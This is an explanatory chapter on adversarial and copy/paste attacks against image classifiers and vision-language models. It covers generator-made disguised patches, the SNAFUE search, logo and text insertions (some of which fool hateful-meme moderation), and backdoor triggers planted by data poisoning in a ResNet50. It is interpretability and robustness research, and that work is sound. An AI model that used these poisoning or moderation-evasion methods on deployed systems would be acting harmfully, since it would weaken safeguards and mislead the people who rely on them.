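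A few of the differences matter more for pasting than for IoU. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because they disagree only about a ball pit in a dining room, which no photograph in the dataset shows. The neuron should respond to that combination under the second formula but not under the first. Pasting a ball pit into a photograph of a dining room and measuring the neuron's activation would show which formula is right.

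## Adversarial features made with an image generator

A neuron's description and output weights can suggest an error to test, but they give the experimenter little control over which error. They can help explain what could make a network mistake a bee for a fly only if one of the described neurons happens to matter to both classes. Casper, Nadeau and Kreiman (2021), in *One Thing to Fool Them All*, started from the two classes instead. They used an optimizer to generate features that push a network from one class towards the other, looked at the results, and pasted natural objects that resembled them into images. One of these objects was the traffic light that made a network classify a bee as a fly. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* is a later version of the same paper.

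The drawings are feature-level attacks, which add something visible that a person can describe. Some animals deceive each other in a similar way. The mimic octopus copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape. Casper and colleagues ran a photograph of a mimic octopus through a ResNet50, a 50-layer ImageNet classifier and the main target of their attacks, and the network labelled it "sea snake".

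### Changing a picture from inside the generator

The researchers used BigGAN, a network trained to produce pictures of the ImageNet classes. Its generator turns random numbers and a class into a picture. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these pictures from real photographs, and the two networks improve by competing with each other.

Casper and colleagues changed only the activations in one layer of the trained generator. They call these activations the latent representation of the picture. The remaining layers then turned the altered activations into pixels.

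An optimizer that controls pixels directly can set each one separately, and it tends to produce noise or busy patterns. If it instead controls activations inside an image generator, it can produce only what the later layers make from them, and those layers have learned to make fur, stripes, eyes and other contents of photographs. Unnatural patterns are still possible, but they are harder to find.

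The researchers used this idea in three ways:

- **Patch.** The generator draws a small square picture, and the researchers paste it into a real photograph. The square covers a sixteenth of the photograph, so it is a quarter as wide and a quarter as high.
- **Region.** The source image comes from the generator too. The optimizer replaces a square portion of one layer's activations, an eighth of the total, and the later layers draw the whole picture from the result. The visible change is not square, because BigGAN contains a mechanism called self-attention that passes information between distant positions.
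- **Generalized patch.** The researchers make a region attack and compare the picture before and after. They smooth the differences, keep the tenth of the pixels that changed most, and cut out that part. It can have any shape, and they can lay it over any image.

A region attack can blend into its surroundings because the generator's later layers produce both together, but it works only in generated images. The other two types can also alter real photographs.

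### What the optimizer minimizes

For all three types, the optimizer looks for the change δ to the generator's activations that minimizes this loss:

average over x, t and l of [ −log(confidence in the target class) + regularization ]

Here x is the source image, t is a random transformation such as blurring, and l is the position of the patch. Region attacks have no l because the altered feature is already part of the image.

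The first part is the targeted cross-entropy. With natural logarithms, it is 0.11 when the confidence in the target class is 0.9, 1.20 when the confidence is 0.3, and 6.91 when the confidence is 0.001. Minimizing the average of these values favours features that work on nearly every image. Suppose one patch reaches a confidence of 0.9 on half of the images and 0.001 on the rest, while another reaches 0.3 on all of them. The first patch has the higher mean confidence, about 0.45, but its average loss is 3.51, compared with 1.20 for the second, so the optimization favours the second patch.

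The type of attack depends on the source images. Using images of many classes produces a universal attack, while using images of only one class, such as bees, produces a class-universal attack that only has to work on that class.

The transformations serve a similar purpose. For patches, the researchers varied colour, rotation and perspective and added blur and noise to imitate the effects of printing and photographing a patch. A patch's effect also depends on its position. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) tested ten existing adversarial patches on a ResNet-50 by pasting them into 50,000 ImageNet photographs at every second pixel position and in three sizes. The tests revealed stable hot spots where the network was more vulnerable. A patch optimized for a single position might depend on such a spot, while one that works on average over many positions has to rely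 more on its own content.

### The disguise terms

Without regularization, the optimizer could simply draw the target class. A patch showing a fly that makes the network answer "fly" wouldn't be much of an attack. Casper and colleagues therefore added terms that reward a patch for looking like something else. They cut out the patch, enlarge it, and pass it through BigGAN's discriminator and an auxiliary classifier, a separate network that judges what the patch looks like on its own. The three main terms are:

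- **Realism.** This term is low when the discriminator rates the patch as a real photograph.
- **Entropy.** This term measures how widely the auxiliary classifier spreads its confidence. It is 0 when one class receives all the confidence and about 6.9 when 1,000 classes share it equally, so minimizing it favours a patch that looks like one definite thing.
- **Distance from the target.** This term is the logarithm of the auxiliary classifier's confidence in the target class. It gets lower as the patch looks less like the target.

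No single term would be enough. This example illustrates why, using invented values for a patch whose target class is "pufferfish". It gives all three terms a weight of 1, although the researchers weighted theirs.

| What the patch shows | Realism | Entropy | Distance from the target | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a pufferfish | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| a meaningless blur | 3.0 | 5.0 | −6.9 | 1.1 |
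| a crane (the bird) | 0.2 | 0.3 | −6.9 | −6.4 |

Only the crane does well on realism, entropy and distance from the target. The pufferfish does well on the first two, and the blur does well on the third. The disguise could be any class except the target, and optimization determined which one, not the researchers.

The auxiliary classifier was a pair of ResNet50s trained to withstand adversarial noise. Casper and colleagues subjectively judged the patches to be more interpretable with these networks than with ordinary ones. An ordinary classifier would also be unreliable for checking whether a patch was disguised, since noise too faint for people to see might make it output "crane".

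Another penalty discouraged abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. For region attacks and generalized patches, the researchers also penalized visible differences from the original picture.

### How well the attacks work

In the first version of the paper, the researchers compared 200 of their patches with 200 patches optimized pixel by pixel, as in the work of Brown and colleagues. The target classes were random, and both kinds of patch started from an image made by the generator. On average, the researchers' patches produced higher confidence in the target class and looked more like a specific object. The resemblance to an object means little, because the researchers measured it with the same auxiliary classifier they had used to optimize the patches. The higher confidence is more surprising, since the disguise terms restrict what the optimizer can produce.

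The later version compares seven variants of the patch attack. One uses the generator and all three disguise terms. Four each omit one of these components, another keeps only the generator, and the last omits all four, which leaves the pixel method. For each variant, the researchers collected 250 disguised attacks, meaning that the network did not assign the patch itself to the target class. They measured each patch's effect on 100 source images. Results varied widely within each variant, partly because some target classes are much harder to reach than others.

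They now judged realism with Inception-v3, a classifier that had not been used to make the patches. The full method and the variant without the discriminator produced the most realistic patches by this measure. The generator may already have made the patches realistic enough that the discriminator made little difference. But Inception-v3 is only a stand-in for a human viewer, and this comparison did not test whether a person could describe the patches correctly.

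The researchers used two sets of ready-made images of the target class as baselines. The natural images produced a mean confidence of 0.0024, and the other set produced 0.0018. Splitting confidence evenly over 1,000 classes would give each class 0.001.

Casper and colleagues also tested whether the patches still work when printed. They made 100 new patches of each kind, printed the ten with the highest mean confidence, and photographed them beside nine household objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. The network had classified each object correctly without a patch.

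| Printed patches | Mean confidence in the target class | Standard deviation | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| made with the generator | 0.312 | 0.318 | 90 |
| optimized pixel by pixel | 0.474 | 0.423 | 90 |

The generator's patches often worked, but they were unreliable, with a standard deviation larger than the mean. The two methods also ranked in the opposite order from the test on digital images. The researchers ran no significance test, because each patch appears in nine photographs and the results are not independent. The gap of 0.162 between the methods would be nearly three standard errors if all 90 photographs counted as separate measurements, but only about one if each patch counted once, which could easily be chance.

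When a printed patch showing a crane was placed beside a pair of sunglasses, the network classified the image as a pufferfish. The network classifies the patch as a crane, as people do, when it is shown as a full-sized image. However, the researchers noticed that the patch's colours and patterning also resemble a pufferfish. They suggest that the crane's finer details fade when the patch is small, leaving the coarser pufferfish-like pattern. They also caution that people can see the resemblance much more easily after being told to look for it.

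The disguise can mislead anyone who wants to learn from the patch. If someone described the patch as a crane and pasted in a photograph of a crane, they would be testing the disguise, while the network might be responding to the spots. Casper and colleagues therefore left out the disguise terms when they wanted to interpret the classifier.

The researchers also tested whether such features fool a network that the optimizer never had access to. They optimized patches and generalized patches against seven other networks at once, including AlexNet, DenseNet121 and a vision transformer, which is not a convolutional network, and then tried them on the ResNet50. Many failed, but a sizeable fraction produced a mean confidence above 0.1. The features in the successful ones cannot be peculiar to a single network, so they are more useful to an attacker but less informative about how the ResNet50 differs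 from other networks.

### From a drawn feature to a natural object

The drawings can reveal both sensible and undesirable associations. When the target was "barbershop", the optimizer produced stripes like those on a barber's pole, which are a reasonable cue. For "bikini", it produced a particular type of skin, which the network shouldn't rely on. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary feature visualization could have found both associations.

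For copy/paste attacks, they proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a source class and a target class, such as "bee" and "fly".
2. Make patches, regions and generalized patches that move images of the source class towards the target.
3. Look through the results for a motif that resembles a natural object.
4. Paste photographs of that object into natural images of the source class and run the classifier.

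This procedure produced the coloured circles that suggested the traffic light. The traffic light changed the classification of one image from "bee", with a confidence of 0.55, to "fly", with a confidence of 0.97.

This is a large change even for an image that the network had classified without much certainty. Before the attack, "fly" had a confidence of at most 0.45 and was less likely than "bee". Afterwards, it was at least 32 times as likely as "bee". By the softmax formula, the difference between the two logits must have shifted by at least 3.7. Lowering the confidence of other classes could not have caused this shift, because the ratio between "fly" and "bee" depends only on their two logits. Covering part of the bee could have caused some or all of the shift, and a test with a grey rectangle of the same size would show how much.

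Features optimized on pictures of Indian elephants contained blue, which suggested pasting in a blue object as another test. Doing so could make the network label an Indian elephant "African elephant". This might be because African elephants more often stand under open sky in the training photographs, so the network learned blue as a cue for them. Counting blue pixels in the photographs of each class would be a simple way to check. Pasting in the same object in red would show whether the colour is responsible.

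For each attack, the researchers tried about ten natural patches, pasted the chosen object into the 50 validation images of the source class, and published the six images with the highest confidence in the target. Both selections make the attack look stronger than it is on a typical image. If an irrelevant object had a one-in-ten chance of producing a striking result, the chance that at least one of ten would do so is about 65%. If confidence in "fly" were spread evenly between 0 and 1 over the 50 images, the best six would average about 0.93, while the mean over all 50 would be 0.5.

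The examples show that a traffic light can produce this error, which is what an attacker needs to know. To judge the explanation, a reader would want the results for all 50 images and for unrelated objects chosen with equal care. Carter and colleagues provide better evidence on how often such an error occurs, because they tested their patches on 1,000 photographs per attack and compared them with noise.

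Casper and colleagues also warn users of their code that the attacks vary in success, and advise them always to run several trials. Repeated trials help find a feature, but the failed ones also matter when evaluating an explanation, because coloured circles that appear in eight out of ten runs are stronger evidence about the network than circles that appear in one. A person still has to recognise the motif and think of a suitable object, a step that later researchers automated.

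### Why the source class matters

The atlas and the neuron descriptions start from features that the network already responds to in photographs. The generator method instead optimizes a feature to work when the rest of the picture shows a bee. Casper and colleagues consider this the method's main advantage, and it could arise from the loss.

Suppose that only two classes matter, and that a picture of a bee gets a logit of 6 for "bee" and 4 for "fly" (the numbers are invented). The confidence in "fly" is then 0.12. The optimizer can add either wings, which both insects have, or coloured circles.

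| Picture of a bee | Logit, bee | Logit, fly | Confidence, fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |
| with more wings | 10 | 8 | 0.12 |
| with coloured circles | 5 | 6 | 0.73 |

An optimizer that only maximizes the logit for "fly" will produce wings, which add 4, rather than circles, which add 2. But wings add just as much to the logit for "bee", so the confidence in "fly" stays the same. The loss for a targeted attack depends on the confidence, so its optimizer will produce circles. This preference is stronger for related classes, because they share more features.

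A feature's effect may also depend on the rest of the image. For example, coloured circles might raise the model's score for "fly" only when they appear with an insect's body. An attack optimized on pictures of bees can find this combination, while a method that examines each feature separately can miss it.

Casper and colleagues compared their method with class impressions, which are feature visualizations of a whole class. They optimized images to maximize the output for each class in their source and target pairs, and displayed six images per class. They found limited evidence of anything like a traffic light in the images for "fly". The images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant". They concluded that the two methods seemed comparable but not redundant.

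This agrees with the reasoning above, but the comparison was informal. The researchers looked for traffic lights and blue after their method had suggested them, so they checked whether the class impressions would have led to the same attacks, not whether they might have led to others. A fairer test would give each method's pictures to people who had not seen the other's, let them propose objects to paste, and count the successful attacks. The researchers say that objective comparisons are difficult when a person has to do the interpreting.

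Class impressions are also a weak substitute for the activation atlas that inspired the comparison. The atlas plots the difference between two attributions, so it can filter out shared features like wings. The comparison supports using the source class in the search, but it doesn't show that a generator is the best way to do so. A later version of the method, tested with human participants, adjusts the generator itself to produce many variations of a feature.

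### Training against the attacks

Once an attack has exposed a weakness, adversarial training adds the altered images to the training set with their correct labels.

Casper and colleagues tried this on five pairs of similar classes, three of which Carter and colleagues had also studied. For each pair and type of attack, they generated 1,024 images. Half belonged to each class, and half were altered, so the network could not learn to tell the classes apart by the presence of an adversarial feature. They trained the network to choose between the two classes and compared its accuracy before and after training. Besides patches and regions, they used channel attacks, which alter the texture of the whole picture by changing a quarter of the channels in one generator layer at every position.

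The table gives the gain in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Pair of classes | Channel | Region | Patch | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great white shark and grey whale | 49 | 29 | 38 | 39 |
| alligator and crocodile | 13 | 29 | 60 | 34 |
| lion and tiger | 29 | 28 | 63 | 40 |
| frying pan and wok | 32 | 39 | 68 | 47 |
| scuba diver and snorkel | 42 | 36 | 69 | 49 |
| mean | 33 | 32 | 60 | 42 |

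Accuracy improved in every case, by 42 points on average. The gains for patches are puzzling if they were measured on the whole mixture of altered and unaltered images. A gain of 69 points means that accuracy began at 31% or lower, but a network that classified the unaltered half correctly would have started with at least 50%. Either the network also misclassified many unaltered images, or the gains were measured on the altered images alone.

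A gain of this kind shows only that a network can learn to resist features like those in its training images. The retrained network may not recognize flies by better features, and an optimizer might find a new weakness in it. Casper and colleagues also warn that resistance to one class of attack does not guarantee resistance to others. Repeating the cycle would be slow because each new attack takes time to optimize, and the more demanding attacks need more screening to find a good one.

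## SNAFUE, an automated search for natural images that mislead a classifier

In the attacks described so far, a person looked at pictures or read descriptions, then chose an object to paste in. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, by Stephen Casper, Kaivalya Hariharan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, automates that choice with a method called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). SNAFUE starts from patches made with an image generator, searches a large collection of photographs for ones that the network represents similarly, and pastes the best matches into pictures. A person is needed only at the end, to describe what the successful photographs have in common.

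A simpler way to find weaknesses is to look through photographs that a network already misclassifies. *NatADiff* (2025) shows one of a school bus beside snowbanks. A gradient heatmap highlights both the bus and the snow, which suggests that a ResNet-50 associates vehicles beside snowbanks with snowploughs. Unlike pasting, this approach is limited to combinations that someone has photographed.

### The search step by step

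The researchers attacked a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. For each pair of a source class and a target class, SNAFUE works as follows:

1. Train 30 synthetic patches with the generator, as in the earlier feature-level attacks but without the terms that reward realism, and keep the ten that work best.
2. Take a pool of natural images as candidates. They need no labels.
3. Run the synthetic patches and the candidates through the network and record the 512 averages that feed its output layer. This list of numbers is the image's embedding.
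4. Weight the embeddings of the synthetic patches, to emphasise what they share and which of them work best.
5. Measure the cosine similarity between each candidate and each synthetic patch. Discard any candidate for which the network ranks the target among its ten most likely classes, and keep the 300 remaining candidates that come closest to any synthetic patch.
6. Paste each of the 300 at random positions into the 50 validation photographs of the source class. Keep the ten that raise the confidence in the target class most.

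The paper reports a pool of 265,457 images. They come from the ImageNet validation set, the smaller TinyImageNet dataset, and two collections of labelled textures, objects and scenes, plus four images for a separate experiment. The counts listed for these sources add up to 245,457, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

Pasting every candidate into all 50 photographs would take about 13 million runs of the network for a single pair of classes. SNAFUE's screening takes 15,000 runs, and it can reuse the candidates' embeddings for every pair. Most of the computing time goes into training the synthetic patches.

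### An example with three neurons

Suppose the embedding has only three numbers, for neurons that respond to stripes, round shapes and fur. The source class is "water tower", the target class is "lighthouse", and there are three synthetic patches. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Stripes | Round shapes | Fur | Mean rise in confidence, lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A | 4 | 2 | 6 | 0.2 |
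| Patch B | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Patch C | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 5 | 2 | 2 | |
| Standard deviation | 1 | 1 | 3.46 | |
| Weight of the neuron | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | |

The weight of each neuron depends on how consistently the patches activate it:

weight of neuron = 1 − standard deviation ÷ mean, or 0 if the result is negative

Only patch A activates the fur neuron, so fur is probably incidental to the attack, and the neuron's weight is 0. Multiplying patch C's activations by the weights changes them from (6, 3, 0) to (4.8, 1.5, 0).

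Each patch also gets a weight, based on its rise in confidence δ:

weight of patch = (δ − lowest δ) ÷ (highest δ − lowest δ)

This gives 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for C. The program now compares four candidates with the weighted patches. The table shows each candidate's highest cosine similarity to any patch.

| Candidate | Embedding | Without weights | With weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| lighthouse | (9, 2, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
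| striped woollen scarf | (5, 1, 2) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| dog | (1, 1, 8) | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| ball | (1, 6, 0) | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The lighthouse matches best, but step 5 discards it because the network recognises it as the target class. The scarf is the next best match. Without the weights, the dog would match nearly as well, only because patch A happens to look furry.

The researchers intended the second set of weights to give the more successful patches more influence, but with the formulas as written in the paper, the weights can hardly do so. Cosine similarity depends only on a vector's direction, and halving every number in patch C leaves its direction unchanged. The weights remove the weakest patch and treat the others alike.

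The neuron weights also have a drawback. If five of the ten patches activate a neuron equally and the other five don't activate it at all, the standard deviation is 1.05 times the mean and the neuron gets a weight of 0. So if a network has two separate weaknesses, and five patches exploit one while five exploit the other, the search could miss both.

Cosine similarity also doesn't measure how strongly an image activates the neurons. A candidate may activate the right neurons in the right proportions but too weakly to change the label, especially when it fills only part of a larger picture, so the screening in step 6 matters.

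### Repeating the nine known attacks

The researchers first ran SNAFUE on the nine successful ImageNet copy/paste attacks they knew of. Three came from the activation atlas, three from MILAN's neuron descriptions and three from the earlier work with image generators. They left out a failed attempt to make traffic lights look like flies.

SNAFUE found successful natural patches for all nine pairs of classes. In most cases the patches showed features similar to those people had found, and some showed features nobody had reported. The researchers judged the similarity themselves, knowing what the earlier attacks had used.

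This is good evidence that a program can choose an object, but weaker evidence for the earlier explanations, because several of them concerned other networks. The atlas described InceptionV1, so a successful attack on grey whales in a ResNet18 shows that a second network can be made to confuse the same two classes, but not that the atlas was right about InceptionV1.

### Five thousand pairs of similar classes

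For a broader search, the researchers used each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source. They paired each source with five targets, the incorrect classes to which the network assigned the highest average confidence on photographs of that source. This produced 5,000 source-target pairs and 50,000 natural patches.

They defined a patch's success rate as the share of patched images that the network assigns to the target, minus the share it assigns to the target without a patch. The subtraction removes errors the network was already making, but not the effect of covering part of the image. Each patch covered 15% of the image, compared with about 6% in the earlier generator experiments.

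Of the 50,000 patches, 3,451 (6.9%) had a success rate of at least 50%. As a control, the researchers cut patches from the centre of photographs of the target class and screened them just as strictly, keeping one in thirty. Of the patches they kept, 10.4% had a success rate that high.

The control's 10.4% is closer to an upper limit than to a chance result, because a piece of a lighthouse should push a picture towards "lighthouse". Step 5 is meant to keep such pieces out of SNAFUE's results, and SNAFUE still reached two thirds of the control's figure with images that the network did not associate with the target. The limit isn't strict, since optimized patches can do better than photographs of the target. A control for chance would take 300 random candidates, apply the same exclusion and keep the best ten. The paper reports no such control, so it is unclear how much the synthetic patches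 contribute to the search.

The best patch reached 50% in 963 of the 5,000 pairs, or 19.3%, although the paper gives 19.5%. All 3,451 successful patches must therefore belong to these 963 pairs, an average of 3.6 per pair. If the successes had been spread at random among the 50,000 patches, about half of the pairs would have had at least one. Either some pairs have a weakness that many similar photographs can exploit, or some pairs are so easily confused that many kinds of patch work.

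In all but one of the 5,000 pairs, at least one patch fooled the network on at least one photograph. This doesn't require a high success rate, because each pair had 500 attempts (ten patches on 50 photographs). An independent 1.7% chance of success on each attempt would give about the same result.

### Choosing and scoring on the same photographs

The success rates are probably too high, because the researchers seem to have scored the patches on the same photographs they used to choose them. The screening used all 50 validation photographs of the source class, and the reported rates are averages over 50 source images. ImageNet has 50 validation photographs per class, and the paper describes no separate set for scoring.

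Suppose that 300 patches all have a true success rate of 30%, and each is tested on 50 photographs. Each should succeed on about 15, but some will do better by luck. If the results are independent, the best of the 300 will succeed on between 24 and 25 photographs on average, or about 49%, and the ten best will average about 45%. The chance that at least one patch will reach 50% is 51%.

The actual bias may be smaller. The program selected patches by their rise in confidence, which varies less by chance than a count of changed labels. It also tested all 300 patches on the same photographs, so an unusually easy set would raise every patch's score, not only those of the selected patches. If the candidates differ a lot in quality, the screening mostly picks patches that really are better. The control patches went through the same selection, so the comparison between 6.9% and 10.4% is more reliable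 than either figure alone. Screening on 25 photographs and scoring on the other 25 would have avoided this bias.

The same bias complicates the researchers' test of the search's settings on 100 random pairs of classes. When they screened more natural patches, the ones they kept scored higher. Some of this increase would happen by luck. If every patch had a true rate of 30%, the best of 30 would score about 44%, and the best of 300 about 49%. Varying the number of synthetic patches from 4 to 64 had little effect. The researchers think that the synthetic patches are largely redundant. If so, the search can run faster with fewer of them, but the redundancy may also cause it to miss some of a network's weaknesses.

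### From clothes to traffic

The researchers also tried source and target classes that have little in common. They were thinking of self-driving cars that fail to detect pedestrians, so they chose ten clothing classes as sources, because clothes often appear with people. The targets were ten traffic-related classes, such as "fire engine", "street sign" and "traffic light".

Most of the synthetic patches fooled the network on more than half of the photographs, but only one of the 1,000 natural patches did. About 54% of the natural patches fooled it on at least one photograph, and 87 of the 100 pairs had such a patch, but fooling it on one photograph in 50 is a success rate of only 2%.

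The gap between the two kinds of patch could mean that no natural image in the pool has the features that make the synthetic patches work, or that SNAFUE failed to find the images that do. Pasting in every candidate for a few of these pairs would show which is true, but would take 13 million runs per pair. The synthetic patches may also work through hidden motifs, a possibility that the traffic light was meant to rule out in the attack on the bee.

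### Describing what the patches share

SNAFUE returns ten photographs, and a person still has to identify what they have in common. The researchers report hundreds of easily described weaknesses and sort them into two kinds.

Some of these weaknesses seem to come from biased training data. Pictures of cats make the network classify envelopes as cartons, perhaps because cats sit in boxes. Pictures of young children make it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle, perhaps because children ride tricycles. Other weaknesses seem to come from how the network represents images. It confuses black and white birds with killer whales, parallel lines with spatulas, and red or orange cars with fiddler crabs. This division resembles the one between the noodle and baseball examples in the activation atlas. Counting the cats in training photographs of cartons and envelopes would similarly check for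 bias in the data.

The paper also lists the ways in which SNAFUE can fail:

- The pool doesn't contain the feature that would fool the network.
- The pool contains it, but the search misses it.
- The patches resemble the target after all. To make the network classify a hippopotamus as an Indian elephant, SNAFUE chose pictures of African elephants.
- The patches have nothing obvious in common, as happened when the target was "dragonfly" and the source was "damselfly".
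- The patches have too much in common. For two breeds of dog, the redbone and the vizsla, several patches showed brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and any of these could have caused the error.

The exclusion step failed to remove the African elephants because it relies on the network under attack. If that network does not rank "Indian elephant" among its top ten classes for a picture of an African elephant, the step keeps the picture, although any person would see the resemblance. The step could also discard useful candidates, since an object that misleads the network is likely to raise the network's score for the target class even on its own. For the dogs, pasting in other images, such as grass with no animal on it, could separate the possible explanations.

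To automate the description as well, the researchers used BLIP, a captioning model, to describe each of the ten patches, and ChatGPT (version 3.5) to summarise the captions. Of the five weaknesses named above, this worked for the cats and the children. For the black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colours, and for the red and orange cars it mentioned vehicles, mainly cars. ChatGPT found no common theme for the parallel lines. The researchers concluded that a person was clearly better at this than these two early models.

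The missing colours matter because, if "birds" were the full explanation, a green parrot should work as well as a magpie. A better captioning model might mention the colours, but it would still be given only the ten winners. If most of the 300 screened candidates showed birds, being a bird wouldn't explain why these ten did best. Giving the model some of the rejected candidates too would help it identify how the winners differ from them.

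Human descriptions also need testing. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) found that SNAFUE's patches were among the most useful for helping people recognise errors planted in a network.

### Later searches

Later projects have mostly attacked vision-language models, which learn from captioned images and can match a picture to any text. *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024) searched for logos that mislead these models. It took about 87,000 logos from a web dataset and pasted each into the corner of test images, without synthetic patches to guide the search. A person then removed logos that depicted the target, which took less than two minutes per task. For "traffic light", the search found logos in a traffic light's colours. Logos picked at random had little effect, so a logo in the corner is not enough to cause the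 errors. SNAFUE's broad search did not include a comparison with random images.

Some of the most effective logos had no clear connection to their target. One set made moderation systems classify hateful memes as harmless, but the researchers could see no link between those logos and harmlessness. An automated search can therefore find a weakness without explaining it.

In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2025), the same group added pieces of text and addressed two problems that affect SNAFUE. They chose the insertions using ten images per class and measured success on different images. They also masked the area each insertion would cover and counted only images that the model still classified correctly with the mask. Success rates reached 90%.

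That figure isn't comparable with SNAFUE's. Some of the tasks had only two possible answers, such as smiling or not, so any error produced the target answer. Text was the most effective insertion, including near misspellings such as "senors" for the class "Senior", which are close to pasting in the class name. Graphics without text were the least effective. The graphics for "Japan" were often red and white designs, which are closer to a copy/paste attack in the sense used here.

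*Refusals That Bend* (2026) applies the comparison with random objects to robots. It inserts ordinary objects into scenes shown to vision-language planners and compares objects chosen for the task with ones drawn from a list of 26 everyday items.

The method most similar to SNAFUE is *DASH* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), which searches for whole photographs in which a vision-language model wrongly reports an object. *DASH* optimized a generated image until the model answered "yes" to a question such as "Can you see a leopard in this image?" while a separate object detector found no leopard. It then retrieved similar real photographs from a web collection of billions and kept those that also produced a false "yes". For each of these, it retrieved up to 50 more to check that the error was not isolated. Across three models and 380 objects, this method and a simpler variant found over 19,000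 clusters of misleading photographs, containing about 950,000 images.

Using a separate detector avoids relying on the model under attack to judge what a picture contains. SNAFUE relied on that model, which is how the African elephants got past it. The simpler variant skips the optimization and searches with text prompts that a language model wrote. For the model PaliGemma, it found 1,892 clusters, compared with 3,895 using optimized images, so optimizing against the model helped the search.

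The optimized images also led to stranger errors, such as PaliGemma detecting a leopard in photographs of beads. Augustin and colleagues point out that some beads have a leopard pattern and are called "leopard beads". The beads in the photographs had no such pattern, but the model may have learned to associate beads with leopards from captions. Pasting plain beads into unrelated photographs would test whether beads alone cause the error.

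## Planted triggers as a test with a known answer

Nobody knows for certain why PaliGemma reports leopards in photographs of beads, or what causes the other natural errors described so far. Pasting in an object can provide evidence for or against an explanation, but there is no known answer to check the explanation against. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues avoided this problem by training a network to make 12 specific mistakes. They then measured how well various interpretation methods helped people identify what causes each one.

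A planted error of this kind is a trojan, or backdoor, and the feature that sets it off is its trigger. Security researchers worry most about triggers that people cannot see, but Casper and colleagues chose visible ones because they were testing tools meant for people. On the AXRP podcast (Filan, 2023), Casper described finding a trojan as an interpretability problem and removing it as a robustness problem.

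### Twelve errors in one network

The researchers planted the trojans by data poisoning. They altered a small number of ImageNet training photographs and trained a ResNet50 for two more passes over the whole set.

For a patch trojan, the researchers pasted a 64-by-64-pixel picture into one in every 3,000 photographs and changed the label to the target class. One patch was a smiley emoji, which makes the network label almost any photograph containing it "bullfrog". They varied the patch's colours and position, added noise and blurred its edges so that the network couldn't just learn to respond to sharp edges.

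For a style trojan, they again altered one photograph in 3,000, this time with style transfer, an algorithm that redraws a photograph with the colours and textures of another image. The network labels a photograph of a piggy bank "ruler" when the photograph is redrawn in the style of a picture of jellybeans.

Natural-feature trojans leave the pixels unchanged. The researchers used an existing detector to find photographs that already contained, for example, a fork, and changed the labels of about one photograph in 1,500. The network then learned to associate forks with "cicada", much as an ordinary network learns to associate them with food.

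The table shows how often each trigger works on validation photographs, according to Casper and colleagues.

| Trigger | Type | Source class | Target class | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| smiley emoji | patch | any | bullfrog | 95.8% |
| clownfish | patch | any | albatross | 93.3% |
| green star | patch | wallet | orangutan | 98.0% |
| strawberry | patch | red wolf | goose | 92.0% |
| jaguar | style | any | vizsla | 98.1% |
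| elephant skin | style | any | ice cream | 100% |
| jellybeans | style | piggy bank | ruler | 96.0% |
| wood grain | style | ladle | capuchin | 82.0% |
| fork | natural feature | any | cicada | 30.8% |
| apple | natural feature | any | bucket | 38.7% |
| sandwich | natural feature | any | cellphone | 37.2% |
| donut | natural feature | any | spoonbill | 42.8% |

The researchers picked the classes at random, so the triggers have no sensible connection to their targets. Four of the triggers are class-universal, meaning they work on images of any class. To restrict the green star to wallets, they paired every altered wallet photograph with a photograph of something else that also had the star but kept its correct label. The extra training reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2.9 percentage points.

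Casper and colleagues argue that a test set cannot reveal a trojan unless it contains the trigger. That keeps the patch and style trojans hidden, but forks and sandwiches appear in ordinary photographs. If forks are as common in the 50,000 validation photographs as in the training set, the detector would find one in about 33 of them, and the network would label about ten of those "cicada". ImageNet has only 50 validation photographs of real cicadas, so anyone who looked through the pictures the network labeled "cicada" would probably notice the forks.

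### Attribution maps against the true location

With a patch trojan, the researchers know which pixels cause the error, so they can grade an attribution map. They planted the same patch triggers in a VGG19, an older convolutional network, and tested 16 attribution methods on both networks, using 100 photographs with triggers pasted in. They scored each map by its correlation with a mask that is 1 on the trigger's pixels and 0 everywhere else.

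The baseline was an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in the picture without using the network. Six of the 16 methods beat it on average, five of them only modestly. Occlusion, which covers one region of the picture at a time and records how much the output changes, was the only method that beat it consistently.

Of the 16 methods, six change parts of the image and measure the effect, and five of these beat the edge-detector baseline on average. The other ten use gradients, and only one of them, the plain gradient map, beat it. A copy/paste attack also changes the image and measures the effect, so this result favours the general approach. But Casper and colleagues caution that occlusion has known difficulties with very small features, large features and sets of features, so it might not do as well on other kinds of error.

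The correlation between a map and a mask of ones and zeros is:

correlation = (mean score inside the trigger − mean score outside) × √(p(1 − p)) ÷ standard deviation of the map

Here p is the share of the picture that the trigger covers. If a picture has eight cells and the trigger fills two, p is 0.25 and √(p(1 − p)) is 0.433. A map that marks only one of the two trigger cells has a mean of 0.5 inside the trigger and 0 outside, with an overall standard deviation of 0.331. Its correlation is 0.5 × 0.433 ÷ 0.331 = 0.65.

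| What the map marks | Trigger cells | Other cells | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the whole trigger | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| half of the trigger | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.65 |
| every cell with strong edges | 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.58 |
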